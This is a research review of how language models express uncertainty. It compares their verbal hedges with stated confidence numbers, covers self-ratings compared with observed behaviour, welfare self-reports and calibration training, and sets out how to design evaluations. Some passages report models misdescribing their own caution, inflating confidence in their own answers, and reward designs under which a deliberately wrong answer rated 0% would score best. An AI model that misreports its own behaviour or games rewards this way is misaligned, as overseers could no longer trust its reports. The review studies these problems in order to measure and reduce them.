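When asked directly for a rating, the models usually gave a 3, while people mostly gave a 4 or 5. The direct ratings still ranked the products fairly well because the occasional 2s went to products people rated lower and the occasional 4s to products people rated higher. Much of the improvement in the distribution of ratings came from having the model write a reaction first. Having the same model then rate that reaction closed about three-quarters of the gap between direct ratings and the anchor method for GPT-4o, and about half for Gemini. The example ratings in the prompt for this second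 step also helped, since the ratings stayed in a narrow range without them.

These results also put a lower limit on how often the digit and the text disagreed. On average, GPT-4o's direct digits were 0.74 away from the human distribution, and the digits based on its written reactions were 0.28 away. The two sets of digits must therefore have been at least 0.46 apart, so at least 46% of the simulated shoppers received a different direct rating from the one based on their written reaction.

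A model can closely match the distribution of human ratings and still rank products poorly. When Gemini received no demographic details, its distribution similarity rose to 0.91, but its ranking score fell from 92% to 50%. Nearly every product had an average human rating close to 4, so a model could match the distribution by being equally positive about all of them.

The surveys test how well a model predicts people. If GPT-4o's written reactions fit human data better than its digits do, they simulate shoppers better, but they aren't better evidence of what the model itself prefers. A match on one question also may not extend to a whole questionnaire. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that a simple classifier could almost always distinguish questionnaires completed by models from those completed by people, with a median AUROC of 0.99. The models answered directly with digits, though, so written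 answers might have done better.

### A model that rates its own words

When the same model writes a reaction and rates it, the rating may reflect the model's habits more than the text. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) compares this to a student marking their own exam and tests embeddings as an independent alternative to self-rating.

Embeddings have a practical weakness, which is that the similarities to different anchors are very close together. For the answer "Maybe. It depends on whether they have what I need", the five similarities ranged only from 0.81 to 0.90. Vera Pichardo therefore stretches them to run from 0 to 1 and converts them to probabilities:

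ŝᵢ = (sᵢ − smallest s)/(largest s − smallest s)

pᵢ = exp(ŝᵢ/τ)/Σ exp(ŝⱼ/τ),

where sᵢ is the similarity to the anchor for rating i, and a smaller τ concentrates the probability on the closest anchor. In the example, the anchor for 3 gets 1.00 and the next closest gets 0.31. With τ at 0.2, a rating of 3 is then about 30 times as likely as the runner-up.

The wording of the anchors also affects the result. In a pilot test with 17 answers, exact matches rose from 9 to 14, mainly because natural anchors such as "Not great. I ran into problems" replaced formal ones such as "I am somewhat dissatisfied."

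Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o rated 69 survey answers written by people, each with an expected rating. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the expected rating exactly on 87% of the answers, and GPT-4o on 83%. Ratings derived from embeddings matched on 67% or 77%, depending on the embedding model. Vera Pichardo then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 345 answers, each meant to express a particular rating, and had three raters score them.

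| Rater of Claude's answers | Exact match | Average error | Variance of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | −0.15 | 0.23 |
| Embeddings | 50% | +0.08 | 0.87 |

Vera Pichardo describes the fourfold difference in variance as compression. Self-rating, which Pichardo initially suspected, is not the main cause, because GPT-4o's errors varied just as little when it rated Claude's text. Small variance isn't a fault in itself, since a perfect rater's errors would have none. Claude also rated its own text slightly more harshly than GPT-4o did, so there is no sign that it favored its own text.

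The experiment can't rule out a bias that Claude and GPT-4o share. The expected rating was the one Claude aimed for when writing each answer, and no person checked how the 345 answers read. Both models' errors could mean that they read the answers too negatively, or that Claude wrote the answers too negatively and both models read them correctly.

### Self-descriptions and behaviour

When the questionnaire is about the model itself, researchers can compare its ratings with its behaviour. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 240 statements about typical chatbot behaviour, such as "I state things plainly without qualifying language". The 25 models rated each statement 30 times from 1 to 5. Their ratings formed five groups, or factors, listed below.

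The 25 models then answered 20 ordinary user requests five times each, giving 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies on the same five qualities, and three judge models rated all of them. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | Self-rating and people | Self-rating and judge models | People and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
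| Deference (withholds its own judgment) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses unclear requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds disclaimers and offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

Self-ratings failed most clearly on guardedness. People and judge models largely agreed on which models were cautious, so the differences were visible in the replies, but the self-ratings did not reflect them. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Instability in the self-ratings does not explain this mismatch, since scores from the first 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or higher with scores from the other 15.

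Verbosity is the partial exception, but with only 25 models, its correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-rated verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). The intervals for the other factors are wide too, so one of them could still have a moderate correlation. The average of the five correlations is estimated more precisely, at 0.09 with an upper limit of 0.18.

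Another explanation, which Contreras suggests, is that survey prompts may bring out a "survey-taking" persona. Unlike in a normal chat, each statement came in a new conversation, with instructions to reply with only a number in a fixed format. If that format changed how the models presented themselves, their ratings might describe the persona accurately but be a poor guide to how the models present themselves in normal chats.

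The study partly tests whether the models adopt one consistent persona when they answer surveys. Besides rating statements, the models answered 60 scenario questions, in which they read a user's request and chose the reply they would be most likely to give. The instructions were nearly the same for both tasks, so a general survey persona should have affected both and produced similar rankings of the models. The rankings were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Noise may explain some of this, because each type of behaviour had only five scenarios, compared with 20 statements. The result still counts against a consistent survey persona and fits better with ratings that depend on the exact form of the question.

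It could also matter whether self-reports and behaviour are collected in the same session. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that earlier studies used separate sessions. They compare separate sessions with a shared one across 11 models and four tasks. Agreement within a shared session would need careful interpretation, because a model that has just rated itself as cautious can see that rating and act accordingly. Even if the survey format explained the whole gap between self-reports and behaviour, a survey score would still be a poor guide to how a model treats its users.

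Contreras's results also give a reason to worry about the bias that Vera Pichardo's experiment could not rule out. Self-rated responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, so a researcher who had used only judge models would have concluded that the self-ratings worked. Models may share an idea of what a good assistant is like and apply it both to themselves and to each other. The difference between the two correlations is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), so this remains a suspicion.

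### Ratings of a model's own states

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) asked models to rate their wellbeing, adapting a 42-item scale that psychologists use to measure qualities such as autonomy and purpose in life. They reasoned that answers that stayed coherent when the prompt changed could be some evidence of a stable welfare state. But the models' answers changed when the prompts were rephrased without changing their meaning, as Martorell and Bianchi (2026) note in *Don't Ask*.

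Martorell and Bianchi compared models' numeric self-ratings with the mood of their text. They had eight open models of one to 27 billion parameters hold 100 conversations of ten turns each. After every turn, they asked the model to rate how happy it was from 0 to 9, then removed the question so that it could not affect later turns. They asked about interest, focus and impulsivity in the same way. For each state, they built a probe from replies the model had written under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or sad. The probe's average reading over the model's latest reply is close to a measure of the mood that reply expresses.

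The ratings had little to do with that mood. Even in the combinations of model and state where the two were clearly related, the probe's reading before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings. Over the ten turns, the average ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the probe readings fell. Readings taken after the question, just as the model began its answer, explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings.

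Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking the question disturbs the state it is meant to measure. The probe readings moved by about three standard deviations, but they moved just as far when the question was about the length of the previous reply. The shift may therefore come from switching from conversation to a one-digit answer, without any change of mood. The stronger relationship after the question is also hard to interpret, because by then the activations may already encode the number the model is about to write.

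The ratings were not arbitrary, however. Steering the models along a probe's direction usually moved the matching rating the expected way, by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average. But a rating followed the probe for its own state more closely than it followed the other three probes in only 9 of 32 combinations. A happiness rating, for example, could depend more on how interested the text sounded than on how happy it sounded. These models are all much smaller than the largest commercial ones, though within this range larger models did no better on either problem.

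Anthropic publishes both ratings and interview findings for its much larger models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 had a mildly positive view of its circumstances and that its self-rated sentiment was highly consistent across interviews. But the model's most frequent concern was that its self-reports might not be valid, since it might answer positively only because of its training. Giving steady positive ratings with that caveat is similar to stating 95% confidence in an answer while writing "I may be wrong".

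Even if the caveat is true, it may not show whether a particular rating is too high or too low, because it also accompanied negative ratings. According to *Section 5: Model Welfare Assessment*, an online digest of Anthropic's report on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, that model rated its sentiment as mildly negative and warned in 83% of its interviews that training might have made its self-reports unreliable.

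Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5's self-rated sentiment was among the highest of any model the company had evaluated, while the emotion it expressed in training and use was neutral to mildly positive, much like that of other models. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the ratings came from interviews about the model's circumstances and the expressed emotion came mostly from its work on tasks.

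Models' estimates of the probability that they are conscious have the same problem as their wellbeing ratings. besthub.dev's *Anthropic CEO Says Claude Might Be Conscious* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 put its own chance of being conscious at 15% to 20%, while doubting that the estimate was valid. Opus 5 gave a 41% chance that it was a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter morally. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that this estimate fell to between 15% and 35% after the model received internal documents and a draft of Anthropic's report. Mowshowitz calls this "stacking the deck", but the drop could also be a reasonable response to new information, and we can't tell which from the change in the number alone. We also can't check the calibration of such estimates, because there are no similar cases with known answers.

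The wording can at least clarify what a number refers to. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic explained the 41% by saying that Opus 5 thought it might deserve moral consideration even without being conscious. A reader who took the figure as a probability of consciousness would have misread it. Likewise, if a model rates its wellbeing 8 out of 9 but writes that it may have no feelings, the rating could mean that any feelings it has are good.

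If the text and the number conflict about the same state, researchers can still learn which is more sensitive to irrelevant changes. Suppose a model rates its happiness at 8 after both a friendly conversation and an abusive one, but writes that the abusive one was unpleasant. The rating is no use for detecting how conversations affect the model. The text doesn't establish that the model felt anything unpleasant, since the model may have learned from human writing how people describe abuse. A rating of 2 after the abusive conversation wouldn't establish it either, because the same training could have produced both the rating and the text.

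## Training and prompting models to make words and numbers agree

Researchers have tried several ways to make models hedge or rate their confidence more accurately. Most of these methods fit either the hedge or the stated number to a target, usually an internal proxy or the share of answers that are right, without comparing the two. If both fit the same target, the hedge and the number also agree.

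### Hedges that follow repeated samples

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT) trains a model on its own answers after adding hedges to them, and it needs no answer key. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, a difficult set of factual questions. They skipped the method's usual step of splitting answers into assertions because nearly every answer made just one. The confidence in an answer was the share of the other nine samples that didn't contradict it. A fixed table, based on how people interpret hedging phrases, matched each confidence level to a hedge, and another language model worked the hedge into the sentence. For example, if the answer is 1955 and seven of the other nine samples don't contradict it, the confidence is 0.78 and the hedge is "quite likely". The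 model then trained on the rewritten answers.

The table shows results for OLMo 2 13B, an open model, on PopQA and two other question sets. Each cell gives the cMFG score for faithful expression, followed by accuracy.

| Version of the model | PopQA | NQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, plain prompt | 0.52, 23.6% | 0.53, 44.7% | 0.53, 66.1% |
| Original, asked to express uncertainty | 0.58, 24.9% | 0.60, 48.0% | 0.59, 69.2% |
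| After FUT | 0.78, 21.9% | 0.76, 41.4% | 0.77, 65.7% |

Compared with the plain prompt, FUT cost at most 3.3 percentage points of accuracy. Compared with asking for uncertainty, it cost up to 6.6.

A cMFG of 0.78 is barely above the 0.75 that a model would get by describing every answer as a coin flip. But this model's hedges ranged from "impossible" to "certain", and the same mix of hedges attached to its answers at random would have scored about 0.63, counting each hedge as the midpoint of its probability range. Much of the improvement therefore came from better-placed hedges.

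Some of those hedges would still confuse a reader. On PopQA, 54% of the answers contained "impossible" or "almost impossible", as in "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." The model writes such a sentence when its samples disagree, which means it doesn't know who directed the film, but the sentence reads like a confident denial. The accuracy scores didn't reflect this problem either, because an answer was counted as right if the correct name appeared anywhere in it, so "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed the film" would count as right if Allen had directed it.

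Eikema and colleagues also trained a separate version of the model to predict the confidence as a number, and it scored 0.81 on PopQA. Words and numbers were therefore about equally easy to learn, but no single model in the experiment gave both.

### Prompts about self-awareness

Prompting is cheaper than training and also works on models whose weights are private. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation). The prompts describe the answering model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and give examples of hedges. They raised a model's average cMFG across ten datasets by up to 0.24 compared with a simple instruction to express uncertainty, and accuracy stayed about the same.

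Much of the gain came from the examples of hedges. On PopQA, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with the simple instruction, about 0.69 with prompts that only encouraged hedging and gave examples, and 0.75 with the full prompts. Across the four models in this comparison, about half to three-quarters of the gain remained without the description of self-awareness. Uniform hedging would also score 0.75, and the main results give only cMFG and accuracy, so they don't show how much of the gain came from well-placed hedges. People preferred answers from the full prompts to those from the simple instruction in 83% of comparisons. Gani and colleagues found that prompts that help ordinary models largely fail on reasoning models.

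*MetaFaith* also reports that methods for improving calibration against correctness can severely damage faithful expression. One of them lowered GPT-4o mini's cMFG score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21. Part of this drop may come from the measure. cMFG can't fall below about 0.25 when each answer makes one assertion and all ten confidence bins contain answers, even if the wording is always as far as possible from the internal confidence. Most scores for the two most damaging methods were below 0.25, so some bins were probably empty.

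### Rewriting an answer to fit a target

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model alone and edit its answers. They first estimate the confidence in an answer as a Beta distribution, using its wording, its token probabilities or agreement among 20 samples. They then correct the mean μ of that distribution with

μ′ = σ(w × logit(μ) + b),

where logit turns a probability into log odds and σ turns the result back into a probability. The values of w and b come from answers marked right or wrong. With w = 1 and b = −1.35, for example, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.70. The system looks up the five hedges whose distributions are closest to the corrected one, and a language model rewrites the answer using them.

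The researchers tested this on five open models and three question sets, fitting the correction on 30% of each set and testing on the rest. The ECE of the rewritten wording was 38% to 43% lower when the confidence came from the original wording, and 45% to 59% lower when it came from sample agreement. Corrections learned on one set also reduced the ECE on the others. The rewritten answers were better calibrated than answers from a model simply told to hedge.

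These figures don't show whether faithful expression improved. Yeh and colleagues report a measure called "faithfulness", but it compares the words with correctness, not with the model's own uncertainty. They checked that the rewriting preserved each answer's content, but didn't report accuracy before and after. The same three small models rated the hedges for the lookup table and scored the rewritten answers, so some of the gain may be specific to how those models interpret hedges.

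The correction leaves the answers in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination. Ranking them better requires a better starting signal, such as agreement among samples instead of the original wording.

### Rewarding an honest number

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a reasoning model for a right answer and gives it nothing for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for a misleading stated number. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

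reward = z − (q − z)².

The penalty is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, while stating 95% earns 0.43.

The formula also has to stop a model from giving an answer it knows is wrong and rating it 0%, which would be perfectly calibrated. That strategy earns zero under this formula, while an honest answer with a chance p of being right earns p² on average. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, so the model would do better with a deliberate mistake. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic reward, but for rating an answer the model has already given.

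*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the Brier formula differently, by averaging the reward over all the confidence thresholds users might set. Some users want an answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right, while others will accept 30%.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. The table also gives averages for six other question sets.

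| Version of the model | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | Other sets: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| The same, without written analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 56.5% | 0.26 |

The last row shows that the model's written analysis contributed to the number. The model normally analyzes its uncertainty in writing before stating its confidence, and its ratings were less accurate when the researchers told it to skip this step. But the reward covered only the answer and the number. The main results don't measure how confident the analysis sounded, so they give no evidence that the hedges improved along with the number.

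Lee and Lee's (2026) *RL-ARC* comes closer to rewarding agreement directly. The model outputs one confidence for its reasoning, r, and another for its answer, a. The reward is the Brier version above, with a as the confidence, minus an extra penalty. For a right answer, the penalty is proportional to (a − r)², the squared gap between the two confidences. For a wrong answer, it is proportional to r², so higher confidence in the reasoning lowers the reward.

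With both penalties, Qwen2.5 7B had an ECE of 0.16 on unfamiliar question sets, compared with 0.20 with Damani and colleagues' reward, and its accuracy rose from 46.0% to 47.3%. The penalty for disagreement didn't improve calibration. Used alone, it gave an ECE of 0.21, while the penalty for confident reasoning behind wrong answers gave 0.15. The AUROC was 0.54 with or without the penalties, so the numbers were still almost useless for finding mistakes. Both r and a are numbers, so this experiment doesn't test hedges either.

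### Training the number, then writing the words

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) improved the words and the number together in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They trained models to put a confidence score after each sentence. They mainly rewarded scores that matched agreement among samples, with smaller rewards for accuracy and calibration. The model also predicted how well its scores would match this agreement, and good responses counted for more when the prediction was accurate. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then replaced the scores with suitable hedges.

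The researchers trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets. They used a revised cMFG that corrects for models whose internal confidence covers only part of the scale. Each cell gives the revised cMFG score, followed by the accuracy.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60, 31% | 0.54, 55% |
| MetaFaith prompts | 0.67, 28% | 0.63, 51% |
| FUT | 0.66, 31% | 0.67, 38% |
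| New method, numbers | 0.84, 41% | 0.83, 57% |
| New method, hedges | 0.82, 41% | 0.83, 57% |

FUT reduced accuracy much more on Qwen3 than in the original study, where the losses were small. The designers of the new method ran the Qwen3 comparison. FUT's training used only short factual questions, while the ten datasets include maths and multiple-choice science.

The hedges and numbers agree here because the rewriting model wrote the hedges to fit the numbers. As in Pham and Tran's system, the words restate the number and don't provide a second assessment.

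### When both outputs are wrong

With all these methods, closer agreement between words and numbers doesn't make either one right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and states 90% confidence every time. It words half of its answers firmly, as in "It was 1955", and gets 40 of those right. It hedges the other half, as in "It may have been 1955", and gets 20 right. Readers take the firm wording to mean 90% and the hedged wording to mean 50%. To remove the mismatch, a developer has the hedged answers rewritten to fit the number, as in "It was almost certainly 1955".

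| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Answers whose words conflict with the number | 50 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| ECE of the number | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| ECE of the words | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| AUROC of the words | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Someone with time to check 50 answers could have checked the hedged ones and found 30 of the 40 mistakes. After the rewriting, they would find about 20 by checking 50 at random.

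FUT would not copy the stated 90%, but it can fail in a similar way. If a model gives the same wrong date in all ten samples, FUT trains it to call that date "certain". Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop models from being confidently wrong. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can fix them. They also warn that a model may copy the style of careful hedging without drawing on its own uncertainty, for instance by hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure person.

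Training models on whether their answers are correct addresses the confident mistakes more directly, but it needs questions with known answers, and the improvement only partly carries over to other question sets. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the expected calibration error (ECE) was seven times as high on the other question sets as on HotpotQA.

### Whether training removes a warning sign

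In the invented case, the mismatch was useful because the hedges contained information that the number lacked, and this can also be true of real models. Terranova and colleagues found that stated percentages were worse calibrated than the hedges models gave when asked for them, so rewriting hedges to fit percentages would often replace the better signal with the worse one. In *SELFDOUBT*, combining the number with the hedges in the reasoning trace predicted mistakes better than either did alone, but combining them would add nothing if training made one a copy of the other.

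The same risk applies to judge models. When Gemini labeled a student's mistake a "Major Error" but still gave 11 marks out of 14, a teacher could see from the critique where to look. Training that rewarded only consistency could lead the judge to write a milder critique and still give 11 marks.

A mismatch can also disappear because the model lowers its rating to reflect its doubt. If a model wavers between 1952 and 1955, lowers its rating from 95% to 70% and writes "probably 1955", the words and the number agree and the reader is still warned. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, ratings were better when they followed a written analysis, which suggests that models can do this. How much warning is lost therefore depends on what the training rewards. Rewarding each output for matching correctness or an internal proxy is safer than rewarding agreement, because a model can reach agreement by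 changing whichever output is easier to change. None of these studies tested whether mismatches predicted mistakes before training and stopped doing so afterwards, so the size of the loss is unknown.

The main argument for removing mismatches is that users need one coherent message. A person who reads "probably" beside 95% may pick whichever supports what they already think. People do act on hedges. In an experiment reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging only the incorrect messages, and all of them, reduced people's acceptance of them from 59% to 34%, with no significant effect on the correct ones. When an imperfect detector placed the hedges, acceptance of correct messages that it had wrongly flagged fell from 87% to 49%. Unnecessary hedges can therefore lead people to reject correct messages, though the experiment didn't pair hedges with conflicting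 numbers.

This argument applies to what users see, and it doesn't require training the model to make its words and numbers agree. A developer can keep the original hedge and number, use both to estimate how likely the answer is to be right, and show the user a single statement based on that estimate. A conflict between the two can still serve as a warning that a person should check the answer, but only if the developer keeps the original outputs and looks at them.

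## Designing an evaluation that collects both

A developer who keeps both a model's hedges and its stated numbers can learn from conflicts between them only if the two are comparable. Whether they are depends on choices that the evaluation's designers should make before seeing any results.

### What the outputs should predict

Designers first have to decide what the number and the wording should predict, because each target needs different data. For correctness they need an answer key, and for internal uncertainty a proxy such as repeated samples. For behaviour, they have to give the model a later decision to make, as Kumaran did by letting models withhold their answers. A signal can predict one of these targets and not another, as Qwen's ratings did in that experiment.

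An evaluation meant to measure the effect on readers needs to include readers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence indicators. Some read a percentage as the chance that the response was right, while others read it as the share of the response that was accurate or came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Eight people are too few to show how common each reading is, but an evaluation should at least ask its readers what they think the percentage means.

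In the researchers' experiment with 5,151 people, indicators of confidence or sources had a small effect on how people judged the chatbot, and the effect disappeared once people learned whether the response was right. Designers should therefore record readers' judgments before revealing the correct answer, since users rarely know it when they decide what to believe.

### One claim, in the same words

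The hedge and the number must refer to the same claim, or some of the apparent mismatches will not be real. "How confident are you?" is too vague after a reply that covers both Finland's admission to the United Nations and its reasons for joining. A better question is "What is the probability that Finland joined the United Nations in 1955?" For longer replies, the designers can split the text into single assertions and collect a number for each.

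The evaluation's designers then have to choose between one call to the model and two. If the model writes the hedge and the number in one reply, it may write the second to fit the first, as with critiques that follow a score. If two separate prompts each ask for an answer, the answers may differ. A compromise is to collect the answer in the model's ordinary wording, without mentioning confidence, and then ask for a number in a second call that includes the question and the answer.

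The second call can include the hedge or leave it out. If it includes "It was probably 1955", the model can base its number on "probably". If it includes only "1955", the number is more independent of the wording, but it may differ from the one a user would get by asking in the same conversation. Running both versions on a sample of the questions would show how much the hedge affects the number.

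The second call should not mention what will happen to low-rated answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) collected confidence before introducing the option to abstain, so that the decision could not influence the rating.

A model's stated confidence in an answer can also depend on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same answers either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The models' confidence percentages averaged 18 points higher for answers presented as their own. When the models instead chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 27 points. Moving the answer from one speaker to the other can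 therefore create or remove a mismatch.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the answer as the user's because this improved calibration. But they asked about all four options for each question, including the three wrong ones, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. The improvement could be smaller for the answers a model would actually give. If the evaluation is about what users see, the answer should stay in the model's own turn.

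Before the main run, the designers can test other wordings of the request. *I-CALM* (2026) checks whether stated confidence stays stable under paraphrases and different scales before using it to decide when to abstain. In *Look It Up* (2025), two wordings gave confidence scores that correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 on 100 questions. A wording check should also report the average difference between the scores, because a correlation doesn't show whether one wording produces higher scores overall. If one wording raised every score by ten points, the correlation would be perfect, but many more scores could exceed a 90% threshold.

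### How far the measurement can change the result

Any internal proxy used for comparison also depends on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured how much such choices affect a comparison between stated numbers and token probabilities. They tested five open models with seven to nine billion parameters on four question sets, for 20 combinations. Each model gave its best guess and the probability that guess was correct. Kim and Kang then varied the other choices while keeping the answer, the stated number and the correctness mark fixed.

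The most important choice was which text to put before the answer. To get a token probability for "1955", a researcher gives the model this text followed by "1955" and averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The text can be the question alone or the full prompt that produced the answer.

| Average over 20 combinations | Stated number | Token probability after the bare question | Token probability after the original prompt |
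|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| ECE | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.308 |

From the same answers, a researcher would conclude that stated numbers separate right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities do if they used the bare question, and worse if they used the original prompt. The token probabilities had a higher AUROC with the original prompt in all 20 combinations, so the prompt changed how they ranked the answers, not just how high they were.

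Large changes in ECE in opposite directions cancelled out, so the average hardly changed. The average token probability rose from 0.15, which was usually too low, to 0.73, which was always too high. The original prompt usually gave better calibration in combinations where the model got more than half the answers right, while the bare question always gave better calibration where it got fewer than half right.

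Kim and Kang measured the gap between the signals by subtracting the token probability's ECE or AUROC from the stated number's. Changing the prompt moved this gap by an average of 0.287 in ECE and 0.189 in AUROC, ignoring direction. With the bare question, the gap averaged 0.304 in ECE and 0.145 in AUROC, so the change was about as large as the gap itself. On each measure, which signal performed better changed in eight combinations, counting only cases where the 95% intervals supported both results.

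Most of the change came from an instruction to give only a short guess. With the bare question, the stated number's AUROC was 0.134 higher on average. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's turn to the model's raised this lead to 0.153. With the instruction added, the stated number's AUROC was 0.019 lower, and with the full confidence prompt it was 0.055 lower. A model given only a question may be about to write a whole sentence, so a one-word answer could get a low probability even when the model is sure of the fact. A report should print the whole prompt, since two prompts that don't mention confidence can give different results.

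The next table shows the average change in the gap from the other choices, with the token probabilities read after each of the two prompts.

| What changed | ECE, bare question | ECE, original prompt | AUROC, bare question | AUROC, original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching to mark answers, instead of a looser rule | 0.181 | 0.005 | 0.033 | 0.027 |
| First token's probability, instead of an average over tokens | 0.054 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.026 |
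| Token probability of the answer key's wording, instead of the model's | 0.054 | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.093 |
| Another way of calculating ECE | up to 0.027 | up to 0.010 | – | – |

Exact matching lowered accuracy by 11 points. After the bare question, the token probabilities were mostly below accuracy and the stated numbers above it, so the stricter marking moved accuracy closer to the token probabilities and further from the stated numbers. After the original prompt, both signals were above accuracy, and the stricter marking worsened both about equally. The third row is a mistake because it compares the probability of one answer with the correctness of another.

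The prompt had about the same effect when the models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and at least as large an effect in four bigger models with up to 72 billion parameters. In base models, its effect on ECE was about half as large. On multiple-choice questions, its effect was mostly small, and it never changed which signal had the better AUROC.

Kim and Kang also gave the models answers to rate. On trivia questions, the models gave the answer key's main form of a correct answer 11 points more confidence than an accepted alternative. Across all the questions, they gave the main form only 6 points more than a plausible wrong answer from another model. An answer's wording can therefore affect its rating more than its correctness does, so a second call should repeat the model's answer exactly.

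They recommend reading token probabilities under the prompt in which the score will be used. A correction fitted under one prompt and applied under the other raised the Brier score by 0.05 to 0.15 on average. They tested only short English answers from models that did not reason first, and they did not test hedges. A similar experiment could keep a hedged answer fixed and vary the method that turns the hedge into a number.

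### Rating the words without the number

The person or judge model rating the hedge should not see the stated number. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts included a note that the text was a revision and had previously scored, say, 2.3. These earlier scores were random and always below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the models gave lower scores on average when they saw the note, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell the most, by 0.71 points. Calling the text a revision may have caused part of the drop. Still, a judge that sees "95%" beside "probably" could plausibly rate the word too high.

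Deleting the number is safer than telling the judge to ignore the note, which did not reduce the effect in the case Kapetanovic and colleagues tried. Similarly, hiding the answer from the judge, as described earlier, is safer than telling it not to use outside knowledge. Tao and colleagues relied on that instruction and told their judges to score only the wording, as did Yeh and colleagues.

The raters also shouldn't know which model wrote the answer. Sadi and colleagues hid this from their two raters, who agreed on 92.5% of the correctness labels they both assigned. Yet both had misapplied the same rule, marking many requests for clarification as wrong answers instead of abstentions. The researchers found this by rereading the labels and changed 247 of them. High agreement doesn't rule out a shared mistake, so someone should compare a sample of the labels with the written definitions.

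### A tolerance chosen in advance

If researchers see the data before choosing how large a gap counts as a mismatch, they can get almost any mismatch rate they want. The best basis for a limit is the range of probabilities that readers infer from each answer. If only an average reading is available, the data from Terranova and colleagues can provide a rough limit. English readers' ranges were 23 points wide on average, so a number could be about 11 points from the middle and still fit a typical range. Their best automatic method missed the average reading by 7.5 points. Adding the two suggests a tolerance of about 20 points. If "probably" means 70%, a stated 85% would pass and 95% would not.

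This tolerance is a convention, so the designers should also report the mismatch rate at 10 and 30 points. If the rate falls from 40% to 2%, most of the gaps are small and may come from the conversion. If it falls only from 25% to 20%, the choice of tolerance hardly matters. Registering the tolerance publicly before the main run lets readers see any later changes. Sadi and colleagues list nine departures from their registered plan, including the second scoring of the hedges.

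### Both outputs against an answer key

If correctness is the target, the designers need a set of answers marked right or wrong. They should calculate ECE and AUROC for the number and for the hedge before combining them, because a good combined score can hide a useless component. They can use half of the marked answers to choose thresholds and the other half to test them. Kim and Kang suggest calling one signal better only when the uncertainty interval for the difference between the two excludes zero.

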